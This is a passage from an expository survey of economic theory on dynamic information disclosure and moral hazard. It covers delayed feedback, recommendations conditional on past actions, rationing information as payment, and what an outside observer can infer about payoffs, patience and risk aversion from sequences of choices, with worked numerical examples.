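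Ely and colleagues suggest that the result may help explain practices at professional services firms, where superiors sometimes hide performance information from junior associates and those promoted sooner may earn more. The two phases remain under several changes to the model, such as letting the employee learn of a success directly or become more productive with practice. If she can succeed any number of times and monitoring her is costly enough, the employer prefers repeated silent phases to full disclosure.

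### A laboratory test

Most of these policies rely on the agent being willing to finish a hard task after learning that someone knew it was hard all along. Du and Shahriar (2024) tested this in an experiment, reported in *Information disclosure in mitigating moral hazard*. An agent considers a task of uncertain difficulty, and the principal can disclose the difficulty immediately, after a delay or not at all. As in the table for h = 0.4, the theory predicts that immediate disclosure leads the agent to do only easy tasks, while delayed disclosure can keep her working on hard ones.

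Delayed disclosure outperformed the other two policies when the principal could not disclose immediately. The advantage disappeared when the principal could have disclosed immediately but chose to delay. Du and Shahriar attribute this to *intention-based reciprocity*, meaning that people respond to the motives behind a choice as well as to its consequences. People seem to cooperate less with a principal who could have been open at the start but decided not to be.

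The baseline theory leaves out this effect. Its agent cares only about her actions and the state, so a disclosure policy works equally well whether the manager chose it or had no alternative. But a little resentment could be enough to change the result. With R = 3, c = 2 and h = 0.4, an employee who learns after round one that the task is hard gains 1 by continuing. She stops if she would give up more than that to avoid rewarding a manager who withheld this information from her. If she knows from the beginning that she would stop in that case, starting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2 to her, so she does not do even the easy tasks.

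The policy that extracts the most work is also the most vulnerable to resentment, because it leaves the employee with an expected payoff of exactly zero. She loses nothing by refusing to start, so any resentment is enough to make her refuse. A manager who worries about this could leave her some of the surplus, for example by revealing every easy task after round one. He might also do better under a company rule that fixes when employees get feedback, since she could then infer nothing about his intentions from the delay.

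## Disclosure that responds to past actions

An intern can spend the morning on a tedious job, at a cost of k to her. In the afternoon she has to predict whether a bill will pass, and she earns 1 if she is right. Her boss knows the answer and wants the job done, but he has only information to offer her. Her payoffs are:

| | Work, predict "pass" | Work, predict "fail" | Skip, predict "pass" | Skip, predict "fail" |
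|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill passes | 1 − k | −k | 1 | 0 |
| Bill fails | −k | 1 − k | 0 | 1 |

Suppose first that what he tells her cannot depend on whether she did the job. She can then follow the rule of skipping the job and making the same prediction she would have made otherwise. The rule is adapted because, by the time she makes her prediction in the afternoon, she has heard everything she would have heard if she had worked. It gains her k in either state if she was going to work, and changes nothing otherwise. Working is therefore truly dominated for every positive k.

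Now suppose he tells her whether the bill will pass if she has done the job, and nothing if she hasn't. Let q be the probability she assigns to the bill passing. If she works, she will predict correctly and earn 1 − k. If she doesn't, her best option is to predict the likelier outcome, which earns her the larger of q and 1 − q on average. She is therefore willing to work if k is no more than the smaller of q and 1 − q. The largest k she will accept is 1/2, when q is 1/2.

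No other policy can make her work at a higher cost, because she can always skip the job and toss a coin to make her prediction. This earns her 1/2 on average in either state, whatever the boss tells her, while working never earns her more than 1 − k. The boss can therefore induce her to work exactly when k is at most 1/2.

With a fixed prior, he may first have to make her less sure. If she is 80% sure that the bill will pass and k is 0.3, the answer is not worth a morning's work to her. But he can begin with a hint that lowers her belief to 70% with probability two-thirds and otherwise makes her certain that the bill will pass. At 70% she is just willing to work for the answer, so she works two-thirds of the time.

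The agency in the freelancer example also had to make its second-day recommendation conditional on the freelancer working the first day. Otherwise, the freelancer would have taken the first day off.

### Sure dominance

Makris and Renou (2023) extend de Oliveira and Lamba's first theorem to signals that depend on past actions in *Information design in multistage games*. The designer still only needs to send recommendations, but she must specify one for every possible sequence of past actions, including those in which the agent disobeyed.

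A deviation rule works only if the agent hears the same recommendations whatever she does. Makris and Renou instead use a *deviation plan*, which specifies what she does at each date given the recommendations she has heard and the actions she has taken. If recommendations don't depend on her actions, multiplying the plan's probabilities across dates gives a deviation rule. If they do, the same plan can lead to different results depending on how the designer reacts to disobedience.

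Let ρ be a *recommendation plan*, which gives the next recommendation after every list of actions. Say that ρ leads to the sequence a if it recommends a for as long as the agent obeys. Write u(D, ρ, ω) for her expected payoff from the deviation plan D when she faces ρ in state ω. The sequence a* is *surely dominated* if some D satisfies

u(D, ρ, ω) > u(a*, ω) for every state ω and every ρ that leads to a*, and

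u(D, ρ, ω) ≥ u(a, ω) for every sequence a, every state ω and every ρ that leads to a.

Makris and Renou prove that a sequence cannot be rationalized exactly when it is surely dominated.

The sequence a fixes the recommendations the agent receives up to and including the date when she first disobeys. After that, ρ can recommend anything. Since D may disobey at random, or only after certain recommendations, the first disobedience can come at any date, and the designer's response can depend on that date. The test must also cover all later recommendations, because a single plan must beat every information structure, including those that give a disobedient agent no useful information.

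For example, the intern's plan "skip the job and predict whatever the boss recommends" fails if the boss recommends the wrong prediction to anyone who skipped. The plan "skip the job and toss a coin" earns 1/2 against every ρ, so it surely dominates working when k is above 1/2. A surely dominated sequence is also truly dominated, because D must also beat recommendations that ignore the agent's actions. The converse is false, and the intern's problem with k at or below 1/2 is a counterexample.

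In the left-right problem from earlier, the designer could not induce "left, right" when signals ignored actions, but can when signals respond to them. Suppose the two states are equally likely and the designer reveals the state after the first choice only if the agent went left. She will then go left again in state 1, for a payoff of 3, and right in state 2, for a payoff of 1, so starting with left has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. Starting with right and getting no news also has an expected payoff of 2, because "right, left" always yields 2 and "right, right" yields 3 or 1 with equal probability. She is therefore willing to start with left, and she then goes right half the time. The rule that used to dominate "left, right" no longer works, because it relies on the second recommendation, which may be useless once she has gone right.

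Makris and Renou's published proof needs a repair. To swap the order of "for every" and "there is", it assumes that the agent's best gain from deviating stays above some positive number across all schemes that sometimes produce a*. But the gain can shrink towards zero as the probability of a* does. De Oliveira and Lamba designed their switching lemma to overcome this same difficulty. The lemma applies here because the designer has finitely many deterministic recommendation plans, so the theorem holds.

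### Distributions

De Oliveira and Lamba wrote in 2025 that extending their two theorems on distributions to signals that respond to past actions was still an open question. For a single agent, much of the answer seems to follow from free information never making her worse off. The harshest response to disobedience is therefore to disclose nothing more, and the designer can threaten this without changing what happens when the agent obeys.

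This gives a test for a joint distribution of sequences and states. After any list of recommendations, obeying must be at least as good for the agent as ignoring all further advice and following the best fixed list of actions from then on. These conditions are linear in the joint distribution, so the argument behind Theorem 3 should also give a test when the observer sees only the sequences.

In the left-right problem, the agent could plan to go right and then left, whatever she hears. This gains her 1 if she would otherwise have gone left and then right, and loses her at most 1 if she would otherwise have gone left twice. "Left, right" can therefore make up at most half of all choices, and the scheme above achieves that maximum. If the payoff from "right, right" in state 1 is 2.9, the maximum is still one half, compared with 1/11 when signals don't depend on past actions.

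### Controlling what one player learns about another

With several players, a designer can disclose what they have done as well as facts about the world. Makris and Renou illustrate this with a game that has no unknown state at all. Player 1 chooses T or B, and player 2 then chooses L or R. An earlier version of the paper by Makris and Renou gives the payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
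| T | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| B | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 learns nothing about the first move, player 1 chooses B, which gives him a higher payoff whatever player 2 does. Player 2 expects this and chooses R, so each gets a payoff of 1. If player 2 sees the first move, she answers T with L and B with R. Player 1 then prefers T, and each gets 2.

A designer who wants to maximise player 1's payoff can do better still. She tosses a fair coin to choose between T and B and privately recommends the result to player 1. She then tells player 2 only whether player 1 obeyed, recommending L if he did and R if he did not. When player 2 hears "L", she thinks T and B are equally likely. L is then worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 to her, the same as R, so she is willing to obey. If the recommendation to player 1 is B, he gets 3 by obeying, his highest possible payoff. If it is T, he gets 2 by obeying and only 1 by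 switching to B, because player 2 would then choose R. His average payoff is 5/2.

Player 1 cannot average more than 5/2, whatever information the players receive. Player 2 can always secure a payoff of 1 by choosing R. In every cell of the table, player 1's payoff plus half of player 2's is at most 3, so if player 2 averages at least 1, player 1 averages at most 5/2.

The designer has to make a recommendation at every history, including those that obedient players never reach. If she gave both recommendations before play began, player 1 would choose B even when told to choose T, since player 2 could no longer respond. The scheme fails for the same reason if player 2 moves first. Although the payoffs are the same, player 1 then always chooses B, and the only possible outcome gives each player 1.

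The scheme also has a worse equilibrium, which gives each player only 1. If player 2 expects player 1 to choose B whatever the coin shows, she always chooses R, which makes B player 1's best reply. The designer therefore needs the players to expect the better equilibrium. *Informational Puts* (2024) studies a dynamic game in which the designer can remove uncertainty about which equilibrium will be played. The designer's disclosures work like a put option that insures players against the risk that later players will not cooperate. Under the best policy, the only equilibrium outcome is the highest path of total participation that any equilibrium could reach.

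Makris and Renou take the order of moves as given. In *Sequential Information Design*, Doval and Ely (2020) let both the order and the information vary, and characterise every outcome that could arise in an equilibrium of some game with the given payoffs. An observer who knew the payoffs in the table but not who moved first could not rule out any of these outcomes.

Doval and Ely admit only games that meet three conditions, called no delegation, know your action, and no partial commitments. The *Supplement to "Sequential Information Design"* (2020) shows that none of these is redundant. For each condition, it gives a game that violates only that one and has an equilibrium their characterisation would miss.

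The better approach depends on what the observer knows. Makris and Renou contrast central banks' weekly auctions, where published rules fix who does what and when, with the Brexit negotiations, which had no such rules. Unlike Doval and Ely's approach, theirs also covers problems in which players' actions change the state.

### Paying with a fixed stock of information

*Contracting over Persistent Information* (Zhao, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2021) works out how a principal should ration information to get an agent to do a tedious job for him as often as possible. There are two possible states, and the true one never changes. The principal cannot pay or dismiss the agent, and he cannot reveal everything on the first day if he wants her to keep doing the job. If she ever refuses when he asks, he tells her nothing more.

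In their example, the agent has these payoffs in each period:

| | Action 0 | Action 1 | Favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| State 1 | 0 | 2 | 1/2 |

The principal gets 1 from each favour. The prior probability of state 1 is 1/3, and both parties value each period at half the one before. If the principal's disclosures could not depend on the agent's actions, she would never do the favour. She could instead choose action 0 with probability 2/3 and action 1 with probability 1/3, which would give her an expected payoff of 2/3 in either state, and she would still receive all his disclosures.

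The best policy starts with a favour for which she has received nothing yet:

| Period | What the principal discloses first | Her belief in state 1 if she does the favour | Probability of the favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | "State 1", with probability 1/12 | 3/11 | 0.92 |
| 3 | "State 1", with probability 5/44 | 7/39 | 0.81 |
| 4 | The state, with probability 23/26 | 1/6 | 0.09 |
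| 5 | The state, if she does not know it yet | – | 0 |

The probabilities in the middle column apply to an agent who does not yet know the state. Each disclosure gives her just enough to make up for the previous favour. In period 1, for example, she gives up 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 by doing the favour. The promised disclosures raise her expected payoff in the later periods from 2/3 to 5/6, which exactly offsets her loss because those periods together have the same weight as period 1.

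We can treat the whole relationship as a budget. An agent who always knew the state would earn 4/3 per period on average, and one who never learned anything would earn 2/3, so the principal has information worth 2/3 to spend. Compared with what an informed agent would earn, a favour costs 1/2 in state 0 and 3/2 in state 1. If favours were equally frequent in both states, the average cost would be 5/6, and the principal could afford them in (2/3)/(5/6) = 80% of periods, weighted by discounting. By revealing state 1 more often than state 0 in the early periods, he shifts favours towards state 0, where they are cheaper. The average cost falls to about 0.797 and the share rises to 84%:

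| Policy | Discounted share of periods with a favour |
|---|---|
| One announcement at the start | 0 |
| Full disclosure after two favours | 75% |
| After each favour, full disclosure with probability 1/4 | 80% |
| The best policy | 84% |

In general, Zhao and colleagues find that the principal stops disclosing if the agent comes to believe the favour is her best action anyway. Otherwise she eventually learns the state for certain, and she learns it later if she is more patient. Sometimes he must disclose something before the first favour, as in the goalposts model, because even the promise of a full answer is not enough to make her start. If she has only two actions, a single announcement at the start is optimal. This agrees with the freelancer example, since both parties here are equally patient.

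The principal does not need full commitment either, because the agent can see whether he makes each promised disclosure and can refuse all further favours if he doesn't. *Learning to Design Information* (2026) also considers a designer who punishes disobedience by leaving the receiver uninformed. It proves that this designer does at least as well as under a static benchmark, and sometimes strictly better.

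### A state that keeps changing

If the state is fixed, the principal has no more information to offer once the agent learns it. In Ball's model the state keeps changing, so the threat to stop disclosing information remains effective.

Suppose a factory manager wants output to match demand, while a market analyst wants it to exceed demand by 3. Each loses the square of the gap between actual output and the output they want. The analyst observes both demand and the manager's output.

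Take two periods with no discounting, and let demand change between them by a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1. Let v be the variance of the manager's estimate of demand after the first report. The analyst asks him to produce b more than he thinks best, and threatens to withhold the second report if he refuses. Obeying costs him b² in the first period. Refusing costs him v + 1 in the second, because he will know neither what she left out nor what has changed since. He therefore obeys if

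b² ≤ v + 1.

If the analyst tells the manager everything in the first period, she can ask for an excess of up to 1. To get more, she has to tell him less, which makes his output less accurate and hurts them both. Her first-period loss is (3 − b)² + v, which is 4 with full disclosure and reaches its minimum of 3.5 when v = 1.25 and b = 1.5. If he obeys, she tells him everything in the second period. He then matches demand exactly, because she has no later information that she could threaten to withhold.

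Ball solves the problem in continuous time with no final date. Suppose demand follows a random walk whose variance grows by 1 per year, both parties discount at 25% a year, and the manager initially knows little. Ball's formulas then give:

| Time since the start | Age of the demand figure reported | Excess output |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.6 months | 2.65 |
| 12 months | 1.3 months | 2.34 |
| 19.5 months and later | 0 | 2 |

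At the start, the analyst makes a partial disclosure and the manager produces the full excess of 3. Her reports then become more up to date, and the excess shrinks. From 19.5 months on, he always knows current demand and still produces 2 too much. If she permanently stopped informing him, his average discounted loss would be the yearly variance divided by the discount rate, or 1/0.25 = 4, which equals the loss from an excess of 2. An analyst who wanted an excess of 2 or less could therefore get it from the first day while keeping him fully informed.

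If demand stopped changing at random, the excess would decline towards zero, because a manager who knew current demand could predict future demand perfectly. If the analyst reports on several independent quantities, she reveals the least persistent first and the most persistent last. Not knowing a persistent quantity does more lasting harm, so withholding it gives her more leverage.

The analyst has this leverage only because she sees what the manager does. Ball notes that without monitoring, the manager would always match output to his estimate of demand, and the analyst would do best to always tell him everything. She needs less commitment than the threat of permanent silence suggests. In a version with discrete periods, when the excess she wants is too large to get with full disclosure, as it is here, she only needs to withhold news for one period after a refusal and then resume the best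 policy for what the manager now knows.

A stronger assumption is that the manager does not observe his own payoffs along the way. A real manager would notice unsold stock and work out much of what the analyst was hiding. Ball expects the same forces to operate as long as the analyst still knows something the manager does not, but the analyst could not ask for as much in return for her reports.

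## What an observer can infer from choices

An outside observer has the designer's problem in reverse, and the same deviation rules tell him which explanations of people's behaviour he can discard.

### When a sequence is too common

Suppose 750 out of 1,000 CEOs invested and then pulled back. Under the model, at most two-thirds would be expected to do this, or about 667, and chance would typically move the count by only about 15. The observer can therefore reject the model. If he had seen 15 out of 20, the share would be the same, but chance could easily explain the excess.

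The observer rejects a set of assumptions, and Bayes' rule is only one of them. He may have the payoffs wrong, for example. If the project returns 5 in the good state instead of 4, the ceiling is exactly 75%. The ceiling is the same if the project returns 4 but CEOs enjoy launching projects and value that enjoyment at a quarter of the cost of one round. The observer would need very good data on payoffs to rule out a mistake of that size.

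Shared signals could also produce the excess. The share would then probably vary more across markets than independent signals allow, so data from many markets would help test this explanation.

Signals that depend on actions could explain a frequency above the ceiling in some problems, but not in the CEO's. A CEO who stays out has no later decision to make, so withholding news would not punish her, and the ceiling stays at two-thirds. In the left-right problem with a payoff of 2.9, such signals raise the ceiling on "left, right" from 1/11 to 1/2. If 30% of people chose that sequence, the observer could reject the model only if he knew that they would have received the same news after going right.

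Finally, the CEOs may reason correctly from a mistaken view of their sources. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) reviews a standard result about agents who are *dynamically consistent*, meaning that after each signal they still want to carry out the plan they made for it. Such an agent behaves like a Bayesian with some subjective theory of how the signals arise, even if the theory is false. A CEO who trusts a worthless market study may be such an agent. An observer who sees an excess of failed projects could not tell from it whether she misuses Bayes' rule or applies it to the wrong probabilities.

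### From rejection to estimation

If the data rule out a return of 4 but not a return of 5, the observer has learned something about the return. This is called *partial identification* because he obtains the set of parameter values consistent with the data under at least one prior and information structure, rather than a single estimate.

De Oliveira and Lamba show how to find this set with deviation rules. For each rule, the observer discards every parameter value at which the rule dominates the observed distribution. The values that remain after every rule has been applied are exactly the possible ones because, by Theorem 3, some rule dominates the observed distribution at every other value. An observer who stops early keeps some values he could have discarded, but he never discards a possible one.

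Take the original CEOs, of whom 50% stayed out, 10% pulled back and 40% invested twice, and let the return v in the good state be unknown. The rule "never invest" gains 1 for each CEO who pulled back and, in the worst case, loses v − 2 for each who invested twice. It dominates the distribution if

0.1 − 0.4(v − 2) > 0,

so v must be at least 2.25. No other rule excludes anything more. However large v is, the CEOs who stayed out may have known that the market was bad.

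If the observer also sees the states, he can put an upper limit on the return. In the original table, one in five of the CEOs who stayed out faced a good market. Replacing "not invest" with "invest twice" would gain them 0.1(v − 2) − 0.4 × 2 on average, which is positive if v is above 10. The return therefore lies between 2.25 and 10, with no assumption about the CEOs' information. If the observer also knew that every CEO who started would learn the state after the first round, he could lower the upper limit to 6, because at any higher return even those with a weak study would have started and waited for the news.

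Data on states are often missing for the people who matter here, because nobody may find out how an abandoned or rejected project would have done. Without those data, the upper limit disappears again. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a related difficulty. One person chooses between a safe option and a risky one, and another gives advice. When the chooser takes the safe option against the advice, no one sees how the risky one would have turned out. The paper constructs two information structures that lead to the same distribution of outcomes, so an observer cannot tell which of the two people knows more.

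Econometricians already use the one-period version of this method to estimate bidders' valuations in auctions and the effect of competition on firms' decisions to enter a market. De Oliveira and Lamba cite this work and suggest that deviation rules could extend such estimates to choices made over time.

### How patient is a firm that waits?

In the technology problem, the unknown parameter is δ, the fraction of its payoff that a firm keeps if it waits. Seeing even one firm wait tells the observer that δ is at least 4/5. Suppose he also knows that a share γ of firms waited and then chose x. This share cannot exceed the ceiling of 3 − 2/δ, and solving γ ≤ 3 − 2/δ for δ gives

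δ ≥ 2/(3 − γ).

So δ is at least the larger of 4/5 and 2/(3 − γ). The second is larger only when γ is above one half. If the share γ is 60%, δ is at least 0.83, and if it is 90%, δ is at least 0.95.

De Oliveira and Lamba give this as the exact set of possible values, which it is if γ is all the observer knows or if every firm waits. Otherwise, the observer can narrow the set further. Suppose 40% of firms waited and chose x, 10% waited and chose y, and 50% bet at once. With γ = 0.4, the formula gives only δ ≥ 4/5. But the deviation rule behind the ceiling changes nothing for firms that bet at once, so the observer can replace γ with the share choosing x *among the firms that waited*. That share is 80%, which gives δ ≥ 0.91. If nearly all the firms that waited made the same bet, waiting cannot have taught them much, so they must have lost little by waiting.

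### What an unused option reveals

The observer can also learn from an option the firm turned down. Take the earlier version of the problem, from de Oliveira and Lamba's 2019 draft, with a second, riskier project that pays 6 or 0. Suppose a firm keeps the original project, waits and then bets on x.

No information can induce these choices if δ is below 8/9, so the observer can raise his lower bound on δ from 4/5 to 8/9. A firm that expected its later bet to be correct more than three-quarters of the time would have kept the riskier project.

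The bound comes from the deviation rule used earlier at δ = 0.85, now with a probability α of tossing a coin and betting at once, and 1 − α of switching to the riskier project. For a firm that was going to follow wx, the gains are:

| | Bet at once | Switch projects | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| State X | 4 − 5δ | δ | α(4 − 6δ) + δ |
| State Y | 4 − 3δ | −3δ | 4α − 3δ |

For a firm that was going to follow wy, the two rows change places. For δ of 4/5 or more, both mixtures are positive when

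3δ/4 < α < δ/(6δ − 4),

and there is such an α exactly when δ is below 8/9. (The draft prints the upper mixture with −δ in place of +δ. With that sign the mixture would be negative for every δ above 4/5, and the second project would teach the observer nothing. The bound of 8/9 follows from the correct sign.)

If the firm had kept the riskier project instead, the observer could conclude only that δ is at least 2/3, since waiting for perfect news would be worth 6δ. Keeping the safer project is stronger evidence of patience because the firm must have been willing to wait for mediocre news.

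### Risk aversion makes more sequences possible

The observer may also be unsure how risk-averse the agent is. Greater risk aversion adds to the individual sequences of choices that some information can induce, and removes none.

To prove this, let u be the payoff function of the more risk-averse agent. A less risk-averse agent then has the payoff function f(u), where f is increasing and convex, meaning that it curves upwards. Suppose no information can make the more risk-averse agent follow the sequence a. By Theorem 1, some deviation rule D dominates a for her. For any sequence b and any state ω,

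Σ D(c | b) f(u(c, ω)) ≥ f(Σ D(c | b) u(c, ω)) ≥ f(u(b, ω)),

where the sums run over all replacements c. The left side is what the less risk-averse agent expects from following D. The first step is *Jensen's inequality*: the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The second step holds because D does not lower the first agent's payoff and f is increasing. For the sequence a, D strictly raises that payoff, so the second inequality is strict. The same rule therefore dominates a for the less risk-averse agent, and no information can make her follow it either.

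Beliefs do not appear in the proof, and de Oliveira and Lamba say they know of no proof that works with information structures directly. The idea comes from game theory, where Weinstein (2016) showed in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior* that greater risk aversion always enlarges the set of rationalizable strategies, roughly those a player could choose while believing that everyone else is rational.

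Suppose the payoffs in the technology problem are money and the firm values an amount m at √m. An even lottery between 5 and 3 is then worth 3.94 for certain to the firm, instead of 4, and the threshold at which waiting becomes possible is δ = 0.79. As risk aversion increases, the threshold falls towards 3/5 but never below it. Below 3/5, the rule "bet on x instead of waiting" still works because it involves no lottery that a risk-averse firm could object to. Weinstein likewise finds that the rationalizable set reaches an upper limit under extreme risk aversion.

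An observer can therefore test a sequence using the most risk-averse payoffs he considers plausible. If he rejects the sequence under those payoffs, he can also reject it for every less risk-averse agent.

The observer cannot do the same with frequencies. Suppose a CEO values a unit of gain half as much as a unit of loss. She can still be induced to invest and pull back, but the prize for investing twice is now worth 1 to her instead of 2, so she breaks even only if she expects to succeed at least half the time. The maximum frequency of pulling back falls from two-thirds to one half. In the technology problem, at δ = 0.79, the change to √m instead raises the maximum frequency of waiting and choosing x from zero to more than one half.

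### Tests that use other data

Everything so far requires the observer to know the payoffs, at least up to a few parameters. Other economists have designed tests for observers who know less about payoffs but have other information. Caplin and Martin (2011), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, use data on how choices vary with the state. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, ask what an experimenter can conclude from subjects' responses to signals. Deb and Renou compare people who share the same information.

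| Test | What the observer sees | What he need not know | What he can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Oliveira and Lamba, one sequence | One agent's choices over time | Prior, information | Truly dominated sequences |
| De Oliveira and Lamba, frequencies | How often each sequence occurs | Prior, information, states | Intermediately dominated distributions |
| Caplin and Martin | How often each action occurs in each state | Payoffs, information | Choices that a wholesale switch would improve, whatever the payoffs |
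| Shmaya and Yariv | Choices after each history of signals | What subjects think the signals mean | Nothing |
| Deb and Renou | Several agents' choices in the same situations | Payoffs, prior, information | Two agents who disagree in opposite directions |

Caplin and Martin's condition, *no improving action switches*, requires that some utility function exist for which the agent could not gain by replacing one action with another every time she takes it. Suppose prize A is behind the left door 80% of the time, prize B is always behind the other door, and a subject chooses each door half the time, wherever the prizes are. When she goes left, she gets A 80% of the time and would have got it only 20% of the time on the right, so she must like A at least as much as B. When she goes right, she must like B at least as much as A, for the same reason. A utility function can therefore explain her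 choices only if she is indifferent between the prizes. In Caplin and Martin's experiment, subjects made many mistakes but always passed this test. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to people with a fixed capacity for attention, who must also be unable to gain by directing their attention differently.

De Oliveira and Lamba compare the condition to true dominance. The condition seems closer to dominance on average, since it uses how often each action is chosen in each state. It also applies to single choices, so an observer who used it on whole sequences would repeat the critics' mistake about the CEO.

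Shmaya and Yariv's "anything goes" result concerns subjects who see signals and repeatedly report which state they think is more likely. Unless the experiment limits what subjects can believe about its design, any pattern of answers is consistent with Bayes' rule under some belief about that design. This includes patterns that look like overconfidence or stubbornness. For example, a subject might guess "mostly red" after drawing one red ball from an urn and "mostly blue" after drawing a second red ball. Her answers are consistent with Bayes' rule if she believes that the experimenter arranges two red balls in a row only when the urn is mostly blue.

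This does not contradict de Oliveira and Lamba. Each guess in such an experiment earns its own reward and is best at some belief, so any sequence of guesses can be optimal if beliefs move in the right way. But the firm that waits gives up part of its later payoff, and the CEO's first payment is worth making only if she may continue. These links between periods let an observer reject a sequence even when he knows nothing about the signals.

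Deb and Renou do not need the payoffs because their setting has several agents. They prove that shared beliefs and fixed thresholds rule out only the pattern described earlier, in which one employer interviews Ann but not Beth and the other does the reverse. If that pattern never occurs, the observer can rank the employers from least to most demanding and find a belief about each applicant that fits every decision. Suitable signals could produce any such list of beliefs by Bayes' rule, so the test checks whether employers share beliefs, not whether they update them correctly. If employers could have arbitrary private information, every pattern would be possible.

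The ranking can be useful on its own. In one of Deb and Renou's examples, two employers each consider the same three men and three women. The first interviews two men and one woman, and the second interviews one man and two women. One man gets an interview only from the first employer and one woman only from the second, so the combined decisions contain the forbidden pattern. The pattern does not occur among the men alone or among the women alone, so the decisions make sense if the first employer sets a lower threshold than the second for men and a higher one for women. Deb and Renou regard this as suggestive evidence that at least one employer treats equally promising men and women differently.
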